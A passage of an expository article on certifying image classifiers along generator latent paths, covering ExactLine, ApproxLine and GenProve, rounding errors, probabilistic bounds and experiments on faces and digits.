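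The second application was integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's output. It averages the gradient of the output along the straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the image being classified. People had always approximated this average from samples. Since the gradient is constant on each of ExactLine's pieces, a finite sum gives the exact value. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, sampling with the recommended number of points had mean relative errors of 24.95%, 24.05% and 45.34%.

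The exact value also allowed a comparison of sampling methods. On the largest network, the standard method needed an average of 269 samples to come within 5% of the exact value, and the trapezoidal rule needed 223. On the smallest network, they needed 137 and 92. These averages exclude images that needed more than 1,000 samples. The official software for integrated gradients later switched to the trapezoidal rule. A few hundred samples can thus replace thousands of exact pieces for this kind of estimate, but the exact result was needed to determine how many samples were enough.

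The third application tested a 2015 hypothesis that adversarial examples, images that a classifier gets wrong after a tiny change, exist because networks behave too much like linear functions. The argument assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same affine region. Sotoudeh and Thakur drew lines from test images to adversarial versions made with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the error. They found many pieces on these lines. For one bird picture on their poster, there are 212.60 pieces per unit of distance in the adversarial direction and 129.46 in a random direction.

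This difference also appeared in other images. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, the median ratio between the two densities was 1.36 for normally trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 1.78 on CIFAR-10. The gradient at the original image also differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250% on average, which counts against a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which many pieces have almost the same slope. This is strong evidence against the assumption of local linearity, but it doesn't explain why an attack based on that assumption works so well.

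The same experiments suggest that training can reduce the computation needed for an exact analysis. At the median, normally trained networks had between 2.5 and 3.4 times as many pieces over the same distance as networks trained with DiffAI, which trains a network to perform well under a verifier's worst-case bounds. Training on adversarial examples reduced the number of pieces over the same distance by about a third on CIFAR-10 but increased it slightly on MNIST, so Sotoudeh and Thakur's conclusion that adversarial training tends to make networks more linear holds mainly for DiffAI. If the pattern carries over to latent paths, a DiffAI-trained classifier would add fewer cuts, but the generator would still add just as many.

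### Smooth activations and the clipped output layer

ExactLine requires piecewise-linear layers. A sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns almost every segment into a curve, which cannot be cut into a finite number of straight pieces. This is a particular problem for generators, because their last layer is often a sigmoid, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, or the similar function tanh, which keeps them between −1 and 1. A softmax at the end of a classifier causes no problem, because it preserves the order of the scores, so the leading class can be found before applying it. As of 2021, according to Sotoudeh and Thakur, nearly all the leading image classifiers included with the software library PyTorch were piecewise-linear. Transformers are not, because their attention layers multiply activations by one another.

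For the generator's last layer there is a simple replacement. Yuan and colleagues use two nested ReLUs, ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), which also keep pixel values between 0 and 1. This function equals 1 for negative x, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there, so it is an upside-down clip. The upright version is

clip(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)),

which equals 0 below 0, x between 0 and 1, and 1 above 1. Either version works, because the layer before it can reverse the sign of x during training.

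Replacing the sigmoid with a clip adds more cuts. Each of a pixel's three colour values can switch at 0 and at 1, so a 64 by 64 colour image can add up to 24,576 cuts to a single piece. The replacement also changes the generator, since a clip and a sigmoid give different pixel values for the same x. Yuan and colleagues report that this change does not reduce what the generator can do, but the certificate applies only to the version with the clip.

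### Rounding errors

ExactLine runs in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of digits, so its results contain rounding errors. The first cut in the loan example lies at 1/3, which has no exact binary form. The program therefore puts the cut in a slightly wrong place, and the coordinate that should be zero there may come out slightly positive or negative. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that such errors were small and unlikely to matter in practice. But a score very close to zero can get the wrong sign, so the computed result is not a strict proof.

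Using exact fractions would close this gap. A network's weights are already fractions, and the algorithm only adds, subtracts, multiplies, divides and compares, so every value on the list can remain a fraction. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest changing their program to work this way, or running it in ordinary arithmetic first and then confirming the result with high-precision numbers. Both options require more computation.

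A proof that assumes exact real-number arithmetic does not cover rounding in the deployed network, where results can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, because rounding drops the 1, but gives 1 if the subtraction comes first. *TAO* (2025) notes that the order of such sums can vary between systems, and that networks verified with real-number arithmetic can fail when run in floating-point arithmetic.

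In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested. They prove that such failures are possible, but give little indication of how often they occur in networks that nobody has tampered with. If an ordinary classifier's scores stay far from the decision boundary along the whole path, rounding is unlikely to change its answer. ExactLine finds the lowest score on the path but does not calculate how large the rounding error could be.

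## How can the number of path pieces be kept manageable without losing soundness?

ExactLine stores the network's activations at every cut, and a good generator produces many cuts. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, which take about 49 kilobytes at four bytes each. A path with 100,000 points therefore takes about 4.9 gigabytes at the image layer alone, and the graphics card that Mirman and colleagues used had 12 gigabytes. Their verifier ApproxLine saves memory by following part of the path exactly and covering the rest with boxes, which no later layer can cut. The boxes also contain points off the path, so ApproxLine may fail to prove a true property, but any property it does prove is true.

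### A list of segments and boxes

At every layer, ApproxLine keeps a list of regions, each either a segment or a box. Each region takes two points to store, either the ends of the segment or the lowest and highest corners of the box. The verifier works with the union of these regions. Each region is convex, but the union need not be, so it can follow a bent path without including a blend of the path's two end images.

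Segments pass through a layer exactly, as they do in ExactLine, and boxes pass through by interval arithmetic. If an affine layer has the weight matrix M and the constants b, a box with centre c and radius r becomes the box with

c′ = Mc + b and r′ = |M|r,

where |M| contains the absolute values of the weights. One box always produces one box.

ReLU layers split segments into pieces but map a box exactly to another box. Affine layers keep segments exact but usually map a box to a slanted shape, which interval arithmetic must enclose in a larger box. For example, suppose one layer computes the sum and difference of two numbers, and the next computes half the sum and half the difference of those results. Together the layers return the original numbers, so a segment comes out unchanged, but interval arithmetic doubles the side lengths of a square box.

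This growth is a reason to create boxes late. Mirman and colleagues also describe a simpler method that covers the whole input set with small boxes and sends each through the network separately, but those boxes start growing at the first affine layer. ApproxLine can instead follow segments exactly through the early layers and turn some into boxes only when the list becomes long.

### Two relaxation operators

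Before any layer, ApproxLine may relax its set, which means replacing it with a larger one that is easier to compute with. It has two operators for this. The bounding-box operator replaces the segment from c to d with the smallest box that contains it, which runs from min(cⱼ, dⱼ) to max(cⱼ, dⱼ) in each coordinate j. The merge operator replaces several boxes with the smallest box that contains them all.

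In the moving-dot example, the first operator loses no precision, because the two segments of the exact path are parallel to the axes and each is its own bounding box. The second operator can make the proof fail. Merging the two segments gives the full unit square, and we can then no longer prove that the smaller pixel value stays below 0.25, as happened with interval arithmetic. Merging only the last 0.2 of the first segment with the first 0.2 of the second gives a box in which neither pixel exceeds 0.2, so the proof still works.

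ExactLine and interval arithmetic are the two extremes of ApproxLine. If ApproxLine never relaxes anything, its list contains only segments, and it is equivalent to ExactLine. If it replaces the latent segment with its bounding box before the first layer, the list contains a single box from then on, which makes the analysis plain interval arithmetic.

### Why ApproxLine is sound

The proof follows the path layer by layer. Let X₀ be the latent path and L₀, L₁, … the layers of the composed network. The true set of activations after layer Lᵢ is Xᵢ₊₁ = Lᵢ[Xᵢ], the set of all the layer's outputs for points in Xᵢ. Let Aᵢ be the union of the regions on ApproxLine's list just before layer Lᵢ. The claim is that Aᵢ contains Xᵢ for every i.

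This is true at the start, because A₀ is the latent path itself. Suppose it is true at layer i. Relaxation replaces Aᵢ with a set A′ᵢ that contains it. ApproxLine then computes the exact image of every segment and a box that contains the image of every box, so the new list covers everything that the layer can produce from A′ᵢ. Together these steps give

Xᵢ₊₁ = Lᵢ[Xᵢ] ⊆ Lᵢ[Aᵢ] ⊆ Lᵢ[A′ᵢ] ⊆ Aᵢ₊₁,

so the claim is also true at the next layer. If all the regions on the final list lie inside the permitted set of outputs, every output on the path does too.

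The soundness argument holds whichever segments ApproxLine turns into boxes, even if they are chosen at random. A poor choice does make the final set larger and the proof less likely to succeed. As with ExactLine, soundness assumes exact arithmetic.

A failed check either disproves the property or leaves it undecided. Segments on the list come only from other segments, so each point on them is a true output for some image on the path. If a segment on the final list contains a forbidden output, the property is false. If only a box contains one, the relaxation may have added that output, and the result is "unknown".

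### Six segments become a segment and a box

Mirman and colleagues illustrate the method with a classifier that takes two numbers as input. In their example, the generator has already produced a chain of four segments with the nodes

(1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2).

The next layer is a ReLU. The first coordinate changes sign halfway along the first segment, at (0, 2.5), and again halfway along the third, at (0, 4). The ReLU also moves the two nodes with a first coordinate of −1 onto the vertical axis. This leaves six segments with the nodes

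(1, 2), (0, 2.5), (0, 3), (0, 3.5), (0, 4), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2).

ApproxLine now replaces the first five segments with the box whose lower corner is (0, 2) and upper corner is (1, 4.5). It keeps the sixth segment, which is by far the longest. The list then holds four points instead of seven, two for the box and two for the segment.

Almost every point in the box is not on the path, because the five segments have no area and the box has an area of 2.5. One added point is (1, 3.25), the average of the path points (1, 2) and (1, 4.5), which any convex set containing the segments must include. The corners (0, 2) and (0, 4.5) lie outside the segments' convex hull, so the box adds them unnecessarily. These extra corners can make a proof fail. The two coordinates add up to at least 2.5 everywhere on the path but only 2 at (0, 2), so ApproxLine could not use the box to prove that the sum stays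 above 2.25.

Other choices of boxes give a different balance between memory and precision:

| What the list contains | Stored points | Total area of the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Six segments | 7 | 0 |
| Five separate boxes and one segment | 12 | 1 |
| One merged box and one segment | 4 | 2.5 |
| One box for the whole chain | 2 | 8.75 |

Five separate boxes would take more memory than the exact path and still add false points, so the saving comes from merging. ApproxLine leaves the long segment as it is because including it would more than triple the area, as shown in the last row.

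ApproxLine could have reached the same box without either cut by creating the box before the ReLU. The first three segments then have a bounding box from (−1, 2) to (1, 4.5), which the ReLU turns into the box from (0, 2) to (1, 4.5). This works for any segments because the ReLU never reverses the order of two values in a coordinate, so it maps the lowest and highest values to the new bounds.

After the ReLU, an affine layer computes scores for two classes. The first class wins everywhere in the box, but the segment contains a point where the first class scores 2.75 and the second scores 3, so the deterministic property does not hold. Keeping all six segments would have led to the same verdict, so the false points did not affect it.

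### Which segments to box

The example is small enough to choose the box by eye. For real networks, Mirman and colleagues use a rule with two parameters, a relaxation percentage p between 0 and 1 and a whole-number clustering parameter k.

The rule applies before each convolutional layer, a type of affine layer in which each neuron sees only a small window of the image. It treats each chain of connected segments separately and changes only chains with more than 1,000 nodes. For a chain with t nodes, ApproxLine finds the p-th percentile of the segment lengths and uses it as a threshold. With p = 0.02, for example, about 2% of the segments are no longer than the threshold. ApproxLine then goes along the chain, replacing each segment with its bounding box. A run of boxes ends when the chain ends, when the run has included more than t/k different endpoints, or when the next segment is longer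 than the threshold. ApproxLine merges the run's boxes into one, keeps the next segment as an exact piece, and starts again with the rest of the chain.

The percentage p determines the maximum length of a segment that can become part of a box. The parameter k limits the size of each box and is roughly the number of boxes a chain would produce if every segment were short enough. Raising p or lowering k therefore makes the analysis coarser.

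Suppose a chain has 2,000 nodes and k is 25. If p is 1, every segment qualifies and each run ends after about 80 segments. The chain becomes 25 boxes separated by 24 single segments, which together need 98 points instead of 2,000. If p is 0.02, only about 40 of the 1,999 segments qualify, and nearly all of the chain remains exact. Mirman and colleagues used p = 0.02 for faces and p = 0.95 for digits.

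Short segments are the cheapest to box because the error grows with length. Let d be the difference between the two ends of a segment, and let m be the weights of a neuron in the next layer. Along the segment, the neuron's input varies by

|m₁d₁ + m₂d₂ + …|,

but in the bounding box it can vary by

|m₁d₁| + |m₂d₂| + ….

The second number is larger whenever some of the changes cancel out. In the face experiments, a neuron in the detector's first layer is connected to a window of 4 by 4 pixels in three colours, or 48 numbers. If all of them rise by 0.001 along a segment, and the neuron has 24 weights of 1 and 24 of −1, their weighted sum does not change, but the box allows it to vary by 0.048. For a segment a hundred times as long, the box would allow 4.8 but save the same amount of memory.

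Whether the segments are neighbours also matters, because a merged box has to cover any gap between its parts. Segments that share an endpoint leave no gap, but merging two short segments from distant parts of the path could produce a very large box.

The saving also depends on boxing neighbouring segments together. If ApproxLine boxes a run of m segments in the middle of a chain, it removes the m − 1 nodes inside the run but adds two points for the box. Boxing three segments therefore saves nothing at first, and boxing one adds two points to the list. A short run can still save memory later, because each further ReLU layer might have cut the segments again but will not cut the box.

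The rule chooses segments to box only by length, so it may box a short one that lies close to the decision boundary, where a few false points are enough to prevent a proof. It also doesn't limit the total size of the list. Ten separate chains of 900 nodes each, 9,000 in total, pass through unchanged because none exceeds the threshold of 1,000, so the graphics card can still run out of memory.

### Starting precise and becoming coarser

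When that happens, Mirman and colleagues make the parameters coarser and restart the analysis from the beginning. They use two schedules. At each restart, schedule A multiplies p by 1.5 and schedule B multiplies it by 3, up to a maximum of 1. Both schedules also multiply k by 0.95, down to a minimum of 5.

Starting from p = 0.02, schedule A reaches p = 1 after ten restarts, and length then no longer protects any segment. If k starts at 100, it has fallen to about 60 by then. Schedule B reaches p = 1 after only four restarts, passing through 0.06, 0.18 and 0.54. If k starts at 200, it is still about 163 at that point. Both schedules relax the limit on length much faster than the limit on box size.

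Many verifiers work in the opposite order, starting with a coarse approximation, which is quick to compute, and refining it until the proof succeeds or time runs out. Mirman and colleagues found that their analyses only occasionally ran out of memory and rarely ran out of time. The most precise setting that usually fits within those limits will then often give the answer on the first attempt, and coarser attempts before it would have been wasted. Starting with that setting also suits the search for tight bounds on a share of the path, where a coarse result is valid but may be too wide to be useful.

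The disadvantage is that a failed attempt can run for a long time before it runs out of memory. In the comparison of methods on faces, the 60-second limit included the time spent on restarts. If most paths were too large for the first setting, starting with a coarse approximation could be faster. ApproxLine also does not become complete as it continues, because each restart moves it further from the exact analysis. A coarse-to-fine method could eventually reach the exact analysis, given enough time and memory.

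Each run of ApproxLine is sound on its own, so repeated attempts do not weaken the guarantee. With random sampling, by contrast, drawing several samples and reporting only the most favourable makes the chance of error higher than the stated confidence implies.

### From ApproxLine to GenProve

Mirman and colleagues (2021) describe GenProve in their abstract as a verifier that captures infinite, non-convex sets of activations and probability distributions over them, and that provides deterministic and probabilistic guarantees. ApproxLine also did all of this, and it handles probabilities by attaching a weight to each region.

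Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), who used GenProve's software, write in *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper*, the instructions for their own certification code, that the implementations of GenProve and ExactLine are almost the same, except that GenProve merges segments into boxes or polyhedra between layers. Switching off a single clustering option turns GenProve into ExactLine, and they ran their exact analyses this way. The 2020 version of the method had a similar setting, p = 0. Taken literally, its rule would still box the shortest segment of a long chain at p = 0, because that segment is not above the threshold, so a separate switch is safer.

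The mention of polyhedra suggests that GenProve may allow more shapes than ApproxLine's segments and boxes. Polyhedra can have slanted sides, so they could exclude false points such as the corner (0, 2) in the example, but they take more memory and computation than boxes. These descriptions don't establish whether GenProve kept ApproxLine's 1,000-node threshold, percentile rule or schedules.

Yuan and colleagues also mention a second use for boxes, in networks with activation functions that are not piecewise-linear. ExactLine cannot handle a sigmoid, but a box can be passed through one. Because a sigmoid always increases, applying it to the lower and upper bounds gives the exact new range of each coordinate. A verifier can therefore box the segments just before a sigmoid layer and continue with a sound analysis, without replacing the sigmoid by a clip. However, it can no longer follow any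 part of the path exactly after that layer.

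## How can one prove what share of a path is classified correctly?

Mirman and colleagues added a moustache to a face by moving its latent vector, and their detector for the attribute "NoBeard" failed on part of the path. A deterministic verifier would return the same result whether the detector was wrong on a thousandth of the path or on nearly all of it. The probabilistic version of ApproxLine proved that the detector was right on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path. The upper bound also proves that the detector was wrong on at least 16.472%.

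Long before anyone verified neural networks, program analysts were concerned with the difference between what can happen and what is likely to happen. Monniaux (2000), in *Abstract interpretation of probabilistic semantics*, gives the example of a copying machine with spare sensors. If enough sensors fail at once, the control program will misjudge the machine's state, so an analysis of what is possible finds a fault however many spares there are. An engineer would rather have an upper bound on the probability of that fault.

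The quantity to bound for a latent path is P = Pr[h(α) ∈ Y], the probability that the classifier's output h(α) lies in the permitted set Y when α is drawn uniformly.

### Pushing a distribution through the layers

If α is random, the activations in every layer are random too. The pushforward of a distribution μ through a layer L is the distribution of the layer's output when its input follows μ. It gives a set W the probability

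L∗μ(W) = μ(L⁻¹(W)),

where L⁻¹(W) contains all the inputs that L maps into W. The first toy detector had the score |2α − 1| − 0.25. The pushforward of a uniform α through this function is the uniform distribution between −0.25 and 0.75, and three quarters of that range is positive. This matches the total length of the two intervals of α on which the score is positive.

Pushing a distribution through two layers in turn gives the same result as pushing it through both at once, so a verifier can work layer by layer, but not with percentages alone. Suppose 90% of the images on a path lie in some set S, and the classifier is right on 90% of S by volume. The part of the path inside S may lie entirely in the other tenth of S, and the classifier could then be wrong on every image on the path. Deterministic proofs do not have this problem, because a classifier that is right everywhere on S is right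 on any path inside S.

The exact distribution has as many pieces as the exact path, so it also takes too much memory. Abstract interpretation is the theory behind the boxes and other shapes that verifiers use to enclose sets of activations. Probabilistic abstract interpretation extends it to distributions. The verifier stores a short description that fits many distributions, always including the true one. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot and Monerau, 2012) sets out a general way to extend ordinary program analyses to probabilities. One of its examples is the property that a program meets a requirement with probability at least 0.7. Mirman and colleagues describe ApproxLine as an instance of this framework and believe it was the first for neural networks.

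The simplest extension ignores the probabilities and uses a box to represent every distribution that lies entirely inside it. If the final box lies inside Y, then P is 1, and if the box and Y do not overlap, P is 0. Otherwise, the bounds are 0 and 1, so this method cannot prove that P lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

ApproxLine therefore gives each region on its list a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The list describes a random process that picks a region with probability equal to its weight, then picks a point in that region. The point is uniformly distributed if the region is a segment, and follows a fixed but unknown distribution if the region is a box.

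Monniaux had used a similar list of weighted regions to analyze computer programs. He first considered requiring the regions to be disjoint, but regions overlap when a program maps different inputs to the same output, as ReLU layers routinely do. Overlaps cause no error in ApproxLine because each region's weight comes from a different stretch of α. Monniaux's weights are only upper limits, which add up to 1.3 in one of his illustrations, and they lead directly to upper bounds on the probability of an event. ApproxLine's weights are exact and give both upper and lower bounds. *Probabilistic Output Analyses for Deterministic Programs* (2020) also derives both kinds of bounds by reusing analyses not designed for probabilities.

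### How the weights change

The list starts with one segment, the latent path, which has weight 1. A piece that covers the values of α from s to t has weight t − s, because α is uniform on an interval of length 1. Suppose a neuron switches at a fraction r of the way along this piece. The cut then lies at α = s + r(t − s), so the new pieces have the weights

r(t − s) and (1 − r)(t − s).

The verifier already needs r to place the cut, so updating a weight takes one extra multiplication. The cut point has probability zero, so it does not matter which piece includes it.

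An affine layer leaves the weights alone and keeps uniform distributions uniform. A random point on the segment from c to d is c + r(d − c), with r uniform between 0 and 1. The layer maps it to

An affine map x ↦ Mx + b sends the line segment from c to d to the segment from c′ = Mc + b to d′ = Md + b. It also preserves proportions along the segment, since M(c + r(d − c)) + b = c′ + r(d′ − c′) for every r between 0 and 1.

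The same r appears on both sides, so the new point is uniformly distributed between the new ends. Once the verifier has made its cuts, a ReLU layer is affine on each piece, so the argument also applies to it. If the layer maps a piece to a single point, that point keeps the piece's weight.

When ApproxLine replaces a segment with its bounding box, it gives the box the segment's weight but no longer tracks where in the box that weight lies. Merging several boxes adds their weights. Later layers move and stretch a box by interval arithmetic without changing its weight. After each of these steps, the true distribution is still one of those that the weighted segments and boxes allow, so the soundness argument for sets of activations also works for sets of distributions.

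The verifier cannot later recover the information it discards at this point. If a uniform segment of weight 0.6 is cut in the middle, each half has weight 0.3, but if a box of weight 0.6 is cut in the middle, the split is unknown, and all the weight may lie in one half.

### From weights to bounds

At the last layer, let e be the total weight of those parts of the segments that lie in Y. Let λⱼ be the weight of box j, and let qⱼ be the unknown share of that weight that lies in Y. Then

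P = e + Σ λⱼqⱼ.

The share qⱼ is 1 if the box lies wholly inside Y and 0 if it does not meet Y at all. For any other box it can be any number from 0 to 1. Choosing 0 for all of these undecided boxes gives the lower bound, and choosing 1 gives the upper bound:

l = e + the total weight of the boxes inside Y,

u = e + the total weight of the boxes that meet Y.

The width u − l is the weight of the undecided boxes, so it cannot exceed the total weight of all boxes. If boxes hold 1% of the path, the bounds are at most one percentage point apart, however large the boxes grow. For the "NoBeard" path, the published bounds leave about 0.006% of the path undecided.

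If Y is the set of outputs in which class t has the highest score, a box lies inside Y when the lower bound for class t is above the upper bound for every other class. The box intersects Y when the upper bound for class t is above the lower bound for every other class. If class t scores between 2 and 3 and the only other class scores between 1 and 2.5, the box is undecided because it intersects Y but does not lie inside it.

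To find e, the verifier cuts the final segments wherever they enter or leave Y. It finds these points by applying ExactLine's formula for sign changes to the margin between class t and each other class. A part of a segment counts toward e only if all the margins are positive there.

ApproxLine chooses which segments to box by their length, but a segment's length need not match its weight. A short segment can carry a lot of weight if the image hardly changes as α increases. Boxing such a segment adds few false points, but the bounds become much wider if the box later turns out to be undecided. A rule that also considered weight might therefore give tighter bounds for the same memory.

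Wide bounds can also be narrowed by splitting the interval of α that led to an undecided box and analysing each part again. The split is made at the input because each half of an interval of α has a known weight, unlike each half of a box in a later layer. Boetius and colleagues automate this kind of splitting for more general input distributions and prove that their algorithm is sound and, under mild conditions, complete. On several benchmarks, it cut solving times from tens of minutes to tens of seconds compared with earlier algorithms.

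### The chain of four segments

In the two-dimensional example in which ApproxLine turned six segments into one box and one segment, the original chain had four segments with the weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The ReLU layer cuts the first and third segments in half, which gives six weights:

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4.

The box covers the first five segments and has their total weight of 0.6. After the last layer, the first class has the highest score everywhere in the box but only on part of the remaining segment. If a segment counts only when all of it satisfies the property, the lower bound is 0.6, which Mirman and colleagues give first. The same all-or-nothing rule gives an upper bound of 1.

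Measuring the segment exactly closes this gap. Before the last layer, the segment starts at a corner of the box, so the first class wins at its start. The margin between the classes changes linearly along it, so the first class wins up to some fraction s and loses after that. Both bounds then become

0.6 + 0.4s.

For instance, if the margin were 0.75 at the start and −0.25 at the end, s would be 0.75 and the share would be exactly 0.9. The box does not make the result less precise here because it lies entirely on the correct side.

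ApproxLine allows for every possible distribution of the weight in a box, because the weight may not be spread evenly. Before the last layer, the first coordinate is exactly zero on three of the five boxed segments, which have a total weight of 0.4, two thirds of the weight in the box. An even spread would give a first coordinate of zero a probability of zero, because the edge of a rectangle has no area.

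Not every method called "probabilistic abstract interpretation" is this cautious. Zhang and Wiklicky (2026), in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, use the name for a method that spreads probability evenly wherever the simplified description has lost the details. In their smallest example, a neuron adds two independent inputs that are uniform between −3 and 3, and the method correctly finds that the sum is positive with probability 1/2. But they describe such results as an average case that is "not safe", so the results are estimates rather than proved bounds.

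### What the percentage measures

The certified share depends on treating α as uniform. Nobody has shown that real heads are spread evenly along the path, so the certified share cannot be taken as the share of real photographs on which the detector works. If a door camera mostly photographs people looking straight at it, images near the middle of the turn should get more weight.

The first toy detector, which fails for α between 0.375 and 0.625, shows how much this can matter:

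| Distribution of α | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 75% |
| Density rising in a straight line from 0 at both ends to 2 in the middle | 56.25% |
| Density falling in a straight line from 2 at both ends to 0 in the middle | 93.75% |

ApproxLine's definition also allows non-uniform distributions on a segment. If F(α) is the probability of drawing a value no greater than α, the piece from s to t has weight F(t) − F(s). Mirman and colleagues used only the uniform distribution in their experiments.

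A certificate for uniform α still says something about other distributions. Suppose that the density of α is nowhere more than K times the uniform density. The probability of failure can then be at most K times as large, so the classifier is right with probability at least

1 − K(1 − l).

With l = 0.75 and K = 2, this guarantees 50%, which is consistent with the last two rows of the table. Without a limit on K, there is no guarantee unless the classifier is right on the whole path, because someone who can choose the pose can pick one that the classifier gets wrong, even if such poses make up only a thousandth of the path.

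A uniform α also does not spread the images evenly along the image path. Yuan and colleagues retrain generators so that images change more steadily with the latent vector. They describe the remaining unevenness with a constant C, where the distance between two images is between 1/C and C times the distance between their latent vectors. They estimated C at 2 for a generator of digits, 3 for faces and for driving scenes, and 5 for CIFAR-10. If C is 3, one step in latent space can still change the image nine times as much as another step of the same size.

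### Why output length gives the wrong weight

Yuan and colleagues call this kind of proof "quantitative" certification, to avoid confusion with methods whose guarantee holds only with high probability. They describe the weight of an output segment as its length divided by the total length. If they mean length in the output space, the weight is a different quantity from the share of α.

Suppose a network compares two photographs and classifies them as "same person" if its score is above 0.5. Along the first 90% of a path, the score falls slowly from 0.6 to 0.5. Along the last 10%, it drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The classification is "same person" on 90% of the path, but the two output segments have lengths of 0.1 and 0.4, so weights based on output length would give a share of only 20%. If the score stayed at 0.6 for the first 90% and then dropped, the first segment would have no length, and the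 stable part of the path would get zero weight.

Lengths in earlier layers do not give the right weights either. For the chain of four segments before the ReLU, they are:

| Segment | Weight | Length | Share of total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) to (−1, 3) | 0.2 | 2.24 | 0.26 |
| (−1, 3) to (−1, 3.5) | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| (−1, 3.5) to (1, 4.5) | 0.2 | 2.24 | 0.26 |
| (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2) | 0.4 | 3.54 | 0.42 |

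The first three segments make up about 58% of the path's length before the ReLU but only about 51% after it, because the layer shortens some of their pieces. Their share of α stays at 60%.

Length gives the right answer in two cases. On the latent path, which is straight, equal lengths correspond to equal intervals of α. When the verifier cuts a single segment, each part's share of the segment's length equals its share of the segment's weight, which is how Mirman and colleagues describe the cutting rule. Yuan and colleagues' wording is correct if it refers to length on the latent path. They used GenProve's software for these calculations, so the loose description probably did not affect their results.

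Their formulas also count each output segment on an all-or-nothing basis. In a test on 100 pairs of face photographs, they proved that opening or closing the eyes, or adding glasses, left the answer unchanged for between 60.3% and 69.7% of the altered images. Under these formulas, the 9.4-percentage-point gap is the weight of regions that contain both answers. Some of those regions may be segments that cross the threshold, and cutting them there would narrow the gap without further analysis of the network.

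## What did the first experiments on faces and digits show?

The tight bounds on the "NoBeard" path are for a single photograph. In the same 2020 experiments, Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on 100 pairs of faces and 100 pairs of handwritten digits, comparing it with exact analysis, random sampling and three zonotope methods. They also used it to compare four generators on images of a turning head.

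### The networks

The face generators reconstruct 64-by-64-pixel CelebA photographs from 32 or 64 latent numbers. Two, VAE32 and VAE64, are variational autoencoders. The other two, CycleAE32 and CycleAE64, adapt CycleGAN, a pair of networks that translate pictures between two styles. CycleAE instead translates between photographs and random latent vectors, so one network becomes the encoder and the other becomes the generator. One discriminator compares the encoder's output with vectors drawn from a normal distribution, and another compares the generator's images with photographs. The aim is a latent space without large gaps, so that every point on a line between two encodings generates a realistic face.

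The generator has 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector has 24,676, so the composed network has nearly 100,000. Earlier work on probabilistic properties by Dvijotham and colleagues gave only upper bounds on the probability of a violation, and used networks that were several orders of magnitude smaller, according to Mirman and colleagues.

The composed network is shallow, however, with three ReLU layers in the generator and two in the detector. The worst-case number of path pieces grows exponentially with depth, so these experiments don't show how ApproxLine would perform on a generator with several dozen layers. The generator also has no sigmoid at the end, so ApproxLine can follow segments through the whole network.

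### One hundred pairs of faces

For the main comparison, Mirman and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of photographs whose 40 attribute labels all matched. The example they print shows the same person twice. They joined the two encodings of each pair by a latent path in CycleAE32, which they had trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. Each method then had 60 seconds per path, on a GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card, to bound the attribute consistency. The results are averages over all pairs and attributes:

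| Method | Seconds per path | Width of the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid zonotope | 0.01 | 1 |
| Sampling | 54.4 | 0.89 |
| Exact analysis | 36.53 | 0.80 |
| ApproxLine | 26.06 | 0.00185 |

Failures counted as bounds of 0 and 1, a width of 1, so the average widths mostly reflect how often each method failed. Exact analysis has a width of 0 when it finishes, so its average of 0.80 means it finished on about 20 of the 100 pairs. A single failure would have added 0.01 to ApproxLine's average width, which is more than the whole average, so ApproxLine must have finished on every pair.

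Exact analysis failed mainly because the graphics card's 12 gigabytes of memory filled up. Some cards now have more than ten times as much, so exact analysis would probably succeed on many more of these paths today. Larger generators could fill that memory too, which would restore ApproxLine's advantage.

The rules of the comparison put sampling at a disadvantage. Mirman and colleagues required a Clopper–Pearson interval narrower than 0.002 at 99.99% confidence, a width they took from ApproxLine's own best result. An attribute with a consistency of 1 needs about 5,000 samples to reach that width, but one with a consistency of 0.9 needs about 1.4 million. They also discarded the first set of samples and drew a new one of the estimated size, which roughly doubled the work. This is good statistical practice, because stopping as soon as an interval looks narrow enough would invalidate the stated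 confidence.

When sampling missed the target, the comparison recorded an interval width of 1, regardless of how many samples had been drawn. With 10,000 samples and a consistency of 0.9, the actual width would have been about 0.023, which is narrow enough for many purposes. The result supports the claim that sampling could rarely match ApproxLine's precision within a minute, but not the broader claim by Mirman and colleagues that ApproxLine scales to larger networks than sampling does.

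The comparison also doesn't show how consistent the detector was on these faces, because Mirman and colleagues published the widths of the bounds but not the bounds themselves. A width of 0.00185 is compatible with an average consistency of 0.99 or 0.70.

### Zonotopes on faces and digits

The hybrid zonotope is a variant of the zonotope that needs less computation and stores part of its error as plain intervals. It took a hundredth of a second per path but proved nothing for any of the 4,000 combinations of a face pair and an attribute. Ordinary zonotopes are more precise, but for the face networks they needed more memory than the graphics card had.

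Mirman and colleagues therefore adapted the networks to MNIST digits, using a VAE with 50 latent dimensions and only 10 epochs of training. The detector has ten outputs, one for each digit, and treats "is a 3" as an attribute like "bald". On 100 pairs of digits, they tested two zonotope verifiers, Zonotope and DeepZono. Both took 0.36 seconds per path, and neither proved anything. Exact analysis finished on every pair, taking 6.12 seconds on average and giving bounds with a width of 0. ApproxLine took 2.97 seconds, but its bounds had an average width of 0.14.

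For these digits, ApproxLine saved about three seconds per path but left 14% of the average path undecided. Exact analysis is the better choice at this size unless speed is very important. ApproxLine's wide bounds come partly from its settings, which let it box far more segments than in the face experiments.

The size of the digit networks is uncertain because the paper gives two sets of numbers:

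| Digit network | Neurons according to the main text | Neurons according to the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 74,128 | 14,512 |
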